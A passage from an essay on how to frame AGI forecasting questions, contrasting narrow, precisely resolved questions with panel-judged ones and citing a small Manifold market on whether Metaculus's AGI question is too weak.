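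A forecaster who needs a firm answer, for example to settle a bet, should choose a narrow question and name the test it uses instead of calling it AGI. A government planning decades ahead is probably better off with a panel question, despite its vagueness, because a precise forecast of the wrong event would mislead it.

Forecasters can also predict how far a question with clear resolution criteria departs from what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve when the Metaculus question on general AI does, based on whether the market's creator would call the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI. The market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but this is weak evidence because the market had only seven traders and one person decides the outcome. A panel the size of LEAP could answer the same question about any of the drafts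 above.
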